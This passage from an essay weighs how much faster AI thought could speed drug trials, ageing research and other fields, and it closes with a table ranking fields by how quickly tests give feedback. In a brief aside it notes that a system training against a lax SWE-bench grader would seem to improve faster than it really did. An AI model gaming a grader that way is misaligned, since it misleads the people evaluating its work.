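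Finding the drug with AI has not shortened the final trial. AJMC (2025) reports that the Phase III trial of nerandomilast, a drug for the same disease from the pharmaceutical company Boehringer Ingelheim, also lasted 52 weeks. The disease progresses slowly, so it takes a long time to see whether a drug slows it.

More effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a drug works twice as well, its trial needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Better thinking could therefore speed up trials by producing better drugs. But even a very effective drug can have side effects that take years to appear.

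Failed drugs waste more time than slow design does. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass Phase 3, so only six or seven in every hundred pass all three. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, the number that passed all three would rise by only 43%. Predicting which drugs work would bring larger gains, but the record there is mixed. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which the company found with AI, failed in an early trial.

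The 2026 paper *El Agente Fármaco*, which presents an AI system for drug discovery, acknowledges that better computational methods have not automatically made drug development more efficient. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due for a decision in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, but its discovery does show that simulation can help find a good molecule. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that zasocitinib beat a rival psoriasis drug in June. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, had long believed it was the better drug but needed a trial to show it.

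Ageing research would gain most from a quicker test, because directly testing whether a drug extends life could take decades. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes an attempt to find one. Researchers applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from proteins in the body, to patients in the 12-week rentosertib trial. The results suggested that the drug might reverse predicted ageing.

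A drug can change the proteins that an aging clock measures without making anyone live longer. Old blood samples from people who have since died could show whether a clock predicts death, but not whether lowering its reading postpones death. Researchers would have to treat people and wait to see how long they live. Amodei concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then.

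### What can be learned only by doing the job

Some data are missing for a different reason. People learn many skills by practice and leave no record that a machine could learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI researchers working inside a data centre could not produce a superintelligence that is good at everything, even if they automated all of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The argument runs as follows:

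1. AI systems become good at the things they practise.
2. For most jobs, the internet has plenty of text about the work but no record of someone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work.
3. A system that learns more from each example gains nothing where there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice doesn't fill the gap. A simulator can't know what customers will prefer until they have chosen.
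5. AI systems therefore have to work throughout the economy to get the data, and that takes ordinary time.

Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude plays poorly even though it can write persuasive advice about it. Reed also reports that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A system that trained itself against such a grader would seem to improve faster than it really did.

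Reed credits related ideas to Herbie Bradley and to Dwarkesh Patel, who has written that a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" is necessary. On this view, progress speeds up while AI systems are working throughout the economy and learning from it, rather than privately within one company.

A common reply is that people don't need a record of thousands of earlier attempts either. A new manager becomes competent within months, and a machine that learned as efficiently could do the same. Premise 1 arguably includes this ability, since human researchers learn on the job. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a learner in isolation, because they would have no realistic problems to test it on. They could test it on unfamiliar games and new programming languages, but success there would be weak evidence that it could run a company.

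Many copies could also pool their experience. If a thousand copies each do a job for 20 hours, they collect 20,000 hours of practice in less than a day, as much as a person gets in ten years. Developers would need a way to combine what the copies had learned. Where feedback is quick, as in customer service, pooling would overcome most of Reed's objection once the system is deployed.

Copies help less when feedback is slow. Suppose it takes a year to find out whether reorganizing a company was a good idea. A thousand copies advising a thousand companies would have a thousand results after a year, more than any human manager sees in a lifetime. But they would need another year to see how well their improved advice worked.

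METR found that models do well on long tasks with checkable answers but don't yet design useful tests of AI systems, which partly fits Reed's view. The tests that models design improved over the past year, but companies also deployed their models widely in that time, so it is unclear whether the improvement required deployment.

### How far speed goes in each field

A simple calculation gives a rough ranking of fields. Suppose that in every field a human researcher thinks for a week between one test and the next, and that a fast mind needs no time at all. The gain is then:

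gain = (one week + time per test) ÷ time per test

| Field and kind of test | Time per test | Successive tests in a year | Gain from instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or software, checked by computer | 1 hour | 8,760 | 169 |
| AI research, small experiment | 1 hour | 8,760 | 169 |
| Chemistry and materials, automated laboratory | 4.5 hours | 1,900 | 38 |
| Cell biology | 1 week | 52 | 2 |
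| Animal experiments | 3 months | 4 | 1.08 |
| AI research, large training run | 3 months | 4 | 1.08 |
| Final-stage drug trials | 1 year | 1 | 1.02 |
| Human ageing | decades | 0 | almost 1 |

The times are illustrative. For example, a mathematician who thinks for a year before having anything to check would gain far more than 169-fold. The order of the fields is more reliable than the numbers. Skills that people learn by practice rank by how quickly they give feedback, so customer service would be near the top and long-term business strategy near the bottom.

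The calculation also assumes that researchers do the same tests as before. Cell biology would move up the table if a simulation replaced nine out of ten experiments, and research on ageing would move up a long way if someone found a reliable ageing clock. Particle physics has no fixed place in the table, because theorists could use up the existing data very quickly and would then have to wait for a new accelerator. Genetics and astronomy have large stores of data that nobody has fully analysed, so a fast mind could make discoveries in those fields for some time before it needed a new measurement.
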